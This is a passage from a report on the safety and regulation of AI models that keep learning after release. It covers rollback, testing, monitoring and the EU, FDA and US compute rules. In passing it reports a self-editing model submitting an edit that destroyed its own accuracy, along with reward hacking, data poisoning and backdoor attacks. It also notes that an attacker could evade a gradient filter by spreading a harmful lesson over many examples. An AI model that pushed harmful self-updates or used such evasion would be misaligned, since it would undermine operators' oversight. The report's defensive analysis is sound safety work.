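The opposite view is that a model that keeps learning should be easier to correct. A frozen model repeats the same fault for every user until its developer releases a new version, while a continuous learner could learn a correction within seconds. A company that can fix problems as they appear also has less need to foresee them all before release. Cursor's response to reward hacking supports this view, since the company could change the reward and let the next training cycles correct the model.

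The repairs that Shao and colleagues tried give weaker support. After self-training had reduced one model's rate of safe answers to 59.5 per cent, a short course of safety training raised it only to 62.75 per cent. Instructing the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent and cut successful attacks from 20.6 to 13.1 per cent. A similar instruction cut harmful shortcuts from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent on average. These simple first attempts all helped, but none restored the behaviour the agent had before it started learning.

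Fast correction also depends on someone noticing the fault, and a model that can learn a correction within seconds can learn a bad lesson just as quickly. The argument for fast correction is therefore strongest when the operator controls who may correct the model and can undo their corrections.

### Going back to an earlier version

The simplest safeguard is to save regular snapshots and restore one when something goes wrong. To resume training exactly, the operator has to save the 32-bit weights and both of Adam's running averages, which take 12.5 TB for the example learner. Daily snapshots over 250 working days would take about 3,100 TB. If the learner updated only an adapter with 1 per cent as many parameters, the adapter snapshots would take 31 TB.

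Restoring an old snapshot also erases anything useful the model has learned since then. If the operator has kept the stream, it can recover that learning by removing the harmful records and training the restored model on the rest. A working day contains 1,440 chunks of 1,000 tokens, and at 48 milliseconds per update, the fully private learner could process them again in just over a minute. As with replay, though, the operator would have to store what its users wrote.

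The operator also has to know when the problem began. The refund agent's operator could have used its logs to find the one incident responsible and deleted the record of it. The self-trained models declined gradually, so there was no single record to remove.

### Tests before an update takes effect

An operator could avoid many rollbacks by testing every new version before anyone uses it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual learning for large models, notes that the tests have to measure what changed since the starting version as well as how good the new version is. They have to be broad and cover safety, because an update could damage any of the model's abilities or safety behavior. For a robot that adapts to one person, *Physical AI* recommends separate tests of its original tasks, its work for that person and its work for other people, with explicit criteria for releasing an update.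 It also recommends retesting the same system after each change, because good results from several separately adapted copies don't show that one copy can keep accumulating changes safely.

Comparing the new version with its parent on identical questions makes small changes easier to detect. Fan and colleagues built this into their self-editing experiment. Both versions answer the same m problems with the same random seeds. If dᵢ is the change in the score on problem i, the estimated effect of the edit and its standard error are

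δ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / m(m − 1)]

Problems that both versions always get right or always get wrong have a dᵢ of zero, so they add little noise. Their experiment also shows why such a test must be able to block an update. The model with 9 billion weights could run paired tests on its edits, but when the protocol left the decision to the model, it submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

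Testing can take longer than learning. Celik and colleagues timed their CaLLM system, which learns from a stream through a pool of adapters, over 500 chunks of 40 examples each. The run took 19.3 hours, including 13.9 hours of testing (72.3 per cent) and 3.6 hours of learning (18.4 per cent). That is about 100 seconds of testing and 26 seconds of learning per chunk.

Those were tests of performance, such as the share of correct answers or the overlap with a reference summary, and none of them measured safety. They also covered only the chunk that had just arrived. When CaLLM learns whole tasks in sequence, Celik and colleagues retest every earlier task after each new one, which for T tasks means

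1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

tests. That is 36 for eight tasks and 190 for nineteen. A worker that learned one new task every working day for a year would need 31,375. An operator would have to test a sample instead, and might miss the skill that had broken.

Safety tests need many questions because serious failures should be rare. If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tests, the operator needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. At 500 tokens per answer, the model generates 1.5 million tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a model the size of the example learner.

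| How often the operator tests | Tokens learned between tests | Test arithmetic compared with learning |
|---|---|---|
| After every chunk | 1,000 | 500 times |
| Every hour | 180,000 | 2.8 times |
| Every eight-hour day | 1.44 million | 35% |
| Every five-day week | 7.2 million | 7% |

The daily test would be cheap. All the questions use the same weights, even if those weights are private, so the operator can process them in one large batch. For a learner with an adapter, the chip time would cost about 9 cents at $2 per chip-hour, excluding the cost of KV caches and grading.

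Tests of long agent tasks, however, could cost more than the learner itself. At a million tokens per task, running 3,000 tasks would cost about $175. Doing so every working day would cost $44,000 a year, compared with about $12,000 for the learner if it uses its chips for 2,000 hours. Each task would also take more than five hours at 50 tokens a second, so the operator could only just finish the tests overnight. KV caches would add a lot to the price at that length.

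### A thousand private learners

With pooled learning, one set of tests covers every user of a new version. Private learners start from the same model but learn from different experience, so each needs its own tests. Running the short daily test on a thousand of them would cost about $90 in chip time, so compute would not be the main obstacle.

Dealing with the results is harder. If an operator checks 1,000 learners every day with a test that wrongly reports a problem 5 per cent of the time, it will get about 50 false alarms a day even when none of the learners has changed. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms, but the operator then needs more test questions to catch the same real problems. Red-teaming by people takes even more work. If a tester spent one week on each learner, a single round would take about 20 years of work.

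An operator could test a random sample of learners, which would show whether drift was common but could easily miss a single poisoned learner. The operator could also let similar users share an adapter, which would leave fewer adapters to test and, if CaLLM's results carry over, might improve learning.

### Limiting which weights may change

Restricting what learning can change also reduces the testing. The usual way is to train only an adapter. In-cell learning (Liu et al.) goes further by keeping the changed weights so close to the originals that rounding them recovers the released file exactly.

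It relies on the way developers compress models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, along with a scale that a block of weights shares. Every code stands for a small range of values, which Liu and colleagues call a cell, and the method moves each weight only within its own cell:

w = ŵ + M · tanh(s · BAᵀ)

Here ŵ is the released value, M limits how far the weight can move, s is a constant, and B and A are narrow trainable matrices like those in LoRA. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push a weight out of its cell. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model.

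The method taught models between 83 and 99 per cent of a collection of real facts. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights learned six tasks in sequence. After each task, rounding recovered the original codes of all 6.9 billion restricted weights.

But keeping the weights close to their old values doesn't keep the behaviour close. Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the original apply to the updated model. In one case where training had gone badly wrong, confining the result to the cells still left a useless model, with a perplexity of about 2 million. In the six-task experiment, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. The model also became worse at learning, and its score on newly learned material fell from 0.761 on the first task to 0.376 on the last.

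An ordinary adapter also leaves the original file intact if the operator keeps the adapter separate. Liu and colleagues found that confining the same update to the cells reduced forgetting in all 16 runs they could compare, so the limit has some value beyond record-keeping. Serving many users this way would take a lot of memory or computation, though. Because tanh acts on each weight separately, a server can't split the update into two narrow multiplications, as it can with LoRA, and would have to store or rebuild a full-size matrix for every user.

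### Filtering the stream

An operator can also choose what the model learns from, and can start by removing harmful text. But the self-trained models became less safe even without harmful text in their training data.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead filters training examples by their effect on the model. It measures the gradient each example would produce and drops those with very large gradients, on the theory that they do most to reverse safety training. Averaged over the whole training sequence, this cut the attack success rate by a factor of 3.6 on Qwen2.5, 2.8 on Qwen3 and 2.4 on Llama 3.1. In the same study, elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights from change, made Llama 3.1 notably less safe.

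A live learner calculates a gradient for every chunk anyway, so measuring its size would take almost no extra compute. The operator would need separate gradients to judge individual records within a chunk. The bigger drawback may be lost learning, because a filter that removes inputs with large gradients could also remove what the learner most needs to know. Google's Titans design treats a large gradient as a sign that an input is surprising and worth storing. On Llama 3.1, filtering made the model safer but did not improve its task performance. An attacker who knew about the filter could also try to spread a harmful lesson over many examples with ordinary gradients.

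### Monitoring and human approval

Testing will miss some faults, so the operator also has to monitor the model while it runs. A second model can read everything the learner writes. If this monitor is frozen, all learners can share it, and batching keeps it cheap. A monitor as large as the example model would cost at most about $228 a year per learner, which is the cost of a frozen worker before counting KV caches. Tests of the monitor would also stay valid, because it doesn't change.

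The operator could send a sample of the learner's requests to the frozen original, using it as a twin as in *SEABench*, and compare their answers. A growing difference would show that the learner was changing, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was an improvement. Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has appeared in use, and a backdoor may not appear until an attacker triggers it.

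Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-edited model, and The Rio Times reports that they also ask for each one to be "evaluated, for safety as well as for the task". Their experiment measured only whether answers were right and whether they finished. Their method would help a reviewer, though, because each edit is a piece of code that a person can read and undo. An ordinary learning step changes millions or billions of numbers, so a reviewer would have to rely on test results.

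People can't approve every update of a continuous learner. At one update every 20 seconds, the example learner makes 360,000 updates in a working year. If each took ten minutes to review, one learner would need 30 full-time reviewers. Reviewing one version a day would take about 42 hours a year, or $4,200 at $100 an hour, which is as much as a learner with a 0.1 per cent adapter costs to run.

To make daily approval possible, the operator could keep two copies of the adapter. One would learn from the stream all day, while the user worked with the other, which would be the last version to have passed its tests and review. The user would have to wait until the next day to benefit from a lesson, much as with a model retrained every night.

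## Laws written for a finished model

Product safety law is mostly written for a finished product, which a company assesses, sells, and assesses again after any important change. An AI worker that learns on the job gives regulators a new version every day if its lessons reach the user overnight, and one every 20 seconds if it applies them at once. It is then unclear when learning has produced a new product and who is responsible for it.

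### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system, to check that it meets requirements such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment.

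*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that Article 3(23) treats a change as substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system that learns continuously could make such a change by accident at any time, so Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

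Much depends on what a provider can determine in advance. An assessor could check a commitment that a hiring system will update every night from recruiters' decisions and that the gap in error rates between men and women will stay below two percentage points. A promise that the system "will learn from experience" does not specify any changes in advance. The Act's explanation, in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a system that gets better at a fixed job. An AGI that teaches itself a new job goes beyond this description and may also have changed its intended purpose.

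Even ordinary retraining can be hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer regularly retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether this change is substantial depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the first assessment. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess what later.

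Another example is a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update then makes the risk model more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarms may now work less well, although nobody has changed them, because their thresholds suit the old scores. If the risk model learned continuously, the scores could shift every day.

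Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, a problem specific to systems that keep learning. If a hiring system learns from who got hired, and its own rankings influenced those decisions, an early bias can reinforce itself. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any loops that remain. The duty concerns the system's design, so it applies whichever version is running.

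As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet, so no provider has had to defend a plan for continued learning under them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. In June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

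### Who answers for what a system has learned

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens to a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

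These rules assume that somebody decides to make the change. With a live learner, the vendor writes the learning algorithm and the customer supplies the data it learns from, but it may be that neither chose the result. Suppose a company's HR staff use a general assistant to summarise applications. Over several months, it learns which candidates they prefer and begins to put them first. The assistant is now close to being a hiring system, although the company bought it as a writing aid.

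CERRE discusses a similar case in which the assistant does not learn, but staff gradually start using it to compare candidates. It concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. It also finds that whoever modifies a system has no apparent duty to tell the original provider, so the provider might never find out.

It is probably most practical to hold the company that controls the updates responsible, since it can pause learning or restore an earlier version. That is usually the vendor for a hosted service, but it is the customer when the customer runs an open model on its own chips. Responsibility also affects who pays for harm, because a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

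### A general-purpose model stays the same model

Large language models also come under separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and according to Mills, the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider, before or after release, belongs to the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, interprets this to mean that the provider's later training never creates a new model. A laboratory could let its model learn from users for ten years, and it would still legally be the same model.

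The provider's duties would continue for those ten years too. It has to keep the documentation up to date. If the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, it also has to assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. This suits a live learner better than the high-risk rules do, because nobody has to decide which update created a new model. But the guidelines don't specify how often the thorough checks should happen, and they aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

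Other companies that modify a model face a different test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the example model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is enough to learn from 5 trillion more tokens. One stream running continuously at 50 tokens a second would take about 3,200 years to produce that many, but a firm that pooled 1,000 such streams would take just over three years.

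The limit can be much lower if the firm doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission then sets the limit at a third of 10²³ FLOP, where 10²³ is the amount of training compute it usually uses to identify a general-purpose model. The same 1,000 streams would reach this lower limit in 40 days. A firm that keeps training an open model therefore has a good reason to find out how much compute the original developer used.

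A firm that uses its modified model only internally may be exempt from all of a provider's duties. As CERRE explains, this exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, affects people's rights or is essential to a service for others. A firm could lose the exemption for a back-office assistant if its customer service gradually came to depend on it.

Compute is also a weak guide to how far behaviour has changed. The narrow fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment and the self-training that made Shao and colleagues' models less safe both took far less than a third of the original compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that whether a change is "significant" requires a case-by-case assessment, so the one-third figure doesn't settle the question alone. Paired tests of the old and new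 models would measure the change in behaviour more directly.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

US regulators have more experience with approving changes in advance. Medical device manufacturers often need separate authorisation for a significant change, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of future changes together with the device if they are covered by a predetermined change control plan. The agency published its first final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

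Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain. For software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, it might look like this:

- **The planned changes.** The manufacturer will retrain the software on images from new models of scanner.
- **The method for developing, validating and releasing them.** This would specify where the images come from, how retraining works, which tests the new version has to pass, and how hospitals will receive it.
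- **An assessment of their impact.** Better results on new scanners might come with worse results on old ones, and the manufacturer has to explain how it will detect and limit this.

After approval, the manufacturer retrains the software, runs the agreed tests and releases the new version if it passes, without applying again for each change the plan covers. A change outside the plan may still need a new application, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether it does. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. When the FDA authorised it in February 2020, the manufacturer already had a plan for later changes.

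The FDA also wants to know whether a change will go to every device or adapt each one to its own hospital or patients, which is the distinction between pooled learning and private weights. One validation covers every hospital if learning is pooled, but if devices learn locally, the manufacturer's plan has to include evidence that the method works wherever a device learns, including at a small hospital with few patients to test it on.

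Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The stroke software has one purpose, and its manufacturer can measure whether it finds more strokes. A general learner, however, could learn bookkeeping one month and contract law the next, and no plan could list every change with a suitable test for each.

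A plan could still work for a general model that does one job, such as bookkeeping. It might limit learning to an adapter, name the data sources, and allow a nightly update if the model still passes fixed tests of bookkeeping and safety. But the model would have to be restricted to bookkeeping, and nothing it learned could take effect until it passed the tests. Updating every 20 seconds would leave no time for thorough validation, so such a plan would in practice rule out the strictest form of continuous learning.

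### When learning crosses a compute threshold

Some duties depend on how much computation has gone into a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

The example learner uses 1.92 × 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from one token. The number of tokens it takes to reach the EU threshold is

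10²⁵ / (1.92 × 10¹¹) ≈ 52 trillion

How long this takes depends almost entirely on whether the model learns from one user or from many.

| Source of learning | To 10²⁵ FLOP, without pre-training | To 10²⁵ FLOP, after 15 trillion tokens of pre-training | To 10²⁶ FLOP, after the same pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream of 50 tokens a second | 33,000 years | 23,500 years | 321,000 years |
| 1,000 streams, pooled | 33 years | 24 years | 321 years |
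| A trillion tokens a day, pooled | 52 days | 37 days | 17 months |

A private learner will never cross either threshold through its own experience. A pooled learner with enough users could be below the EU threshold at release and above it five or six weeks later. Learning from a trillion tokens a day would take about 5,600 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, which is well within a large laboratory's means.

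The Commission expects providers to plan for this. A provider whose model starts below the threshold has to monitor its compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. A company that knew it would train on a trillion tokens a day would have to give notice almost at the start.

The provider can argue that the model has no high-impact capabilities despite its training compute. Even if the Commission agrees, the provider has to notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Those facts include the model's abilities, which are supposed to keep changing in a live learner.

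Learning in use may not count towards the compute total. Recital 111 of the Act refers to activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training and fine-tuning. But the guidelines' instruction to monitor compute over the model's whole life suggests that learning in use does count, and this reading makes more sense for a model that does much of its learning after release.

It is also unclear how to count private copies. A million copies, each working 2,000 hours a year, would together process 360 trillion tokens a year. They would cross the threshold in about 38 days if counted as one model, but no copy would come near it if each were counted separately. The Commission's broad concept of a model leaves room for counting them together, although the combined total would be a poor measure of what any copy can do, because no single copy has learned from all those tokens.

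California's SB 53 is clearer about later training. The training compute total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. Learning from users would presumably count as one of these. According to the National Law Review, the law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later.

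A customer who teaches an existing model would rarely come under SB 53. The law's definition of a frontier developer appears to require that the company itself used 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how much computation the original developer used. The EU's one-third rule could affect such a customer much sooner.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Amendments described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) bring it into line with California's law, so it should count later training in much the same way. Both states also use revenue to define the large developers that have extra duties, which is a change for New York, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The July text of a federal bill, the US House of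 Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's formula almost word for word.

Even after counting its compute, a developer still has to work out when to publish new information. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that the Act requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. A laboratory that releases a new version every five hours can't sensibly publish a full report each time, but if it never publishes another, its original report will eventually describe a model that no longer exists. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking powers under the Act and could set a reporting schedule or a measure of how much change requires a new report.

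### Regulating how a system learns

Regulators could approve how a system learns instead of each version it produces. They would assess where its data comes from, which weights can change, what tests an update has to pass, and how the operator monitors the system and restores an earlier version. The AI Act's exception for planned changes and the FDA's change control plans already work partly like this.

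The main argument for regulating the learning process instead of approving each version is that no authority can review an update every 20 seconds. Most of the process stays the same, so a regulator could study it thoroughly once and then inspect the records. Approving each version could also make systems less safe, because a company that needed permission for every change might delay fixing a known fault. CERRE warns against rules that discourage providers from improving their systems and wants routine updates to remain exempt. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to its work on the subject and would benefit from such an exemption, but the argument is sound for corrections that matter to safety.

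The approach works only if a good process reliably produces a good system, and the evidence for that is poor. An inspector who looked only at the training data would probably have approved the self-training that made Shao and colleagues' models less safe. A permit for learning therefore has to limit how the system behaves, and the operator has to test whether the system stays within those limits.

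Those tests should compare the system with the version the regulator assessed as well as the previous day's version. If each daily update is allowed to lose up to 0.1 percentage points on a safety test, a system could pass every day and still lose 25 points in 250 working days. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would add to the cost of compliance. That cost seems justified for a learner that changes every day.

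Investigators also need to know which version caused an accident. They can rerun a frozen model from the same file, but for a model that keeps learning, they need either the weights from that moment or an earlier snapshot and a record of everything the system learned afterwards. A permit could require operators to keep snapshots and records, but that may conflict with privacy rules.

General-purpose systems are the hardest to fit into this approach. A permit for a hiring system can set limits on hiring errors. But a general assistant usually has no conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to compare it with, as CERRE points out. Regulators could require the provider to create a baseline by testing a broad range of abilities and safety behaviour before learning begins. They could also require a new assessment whenever the system takes on a new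 kind of high-risk work, even if its weights have hardly changed.
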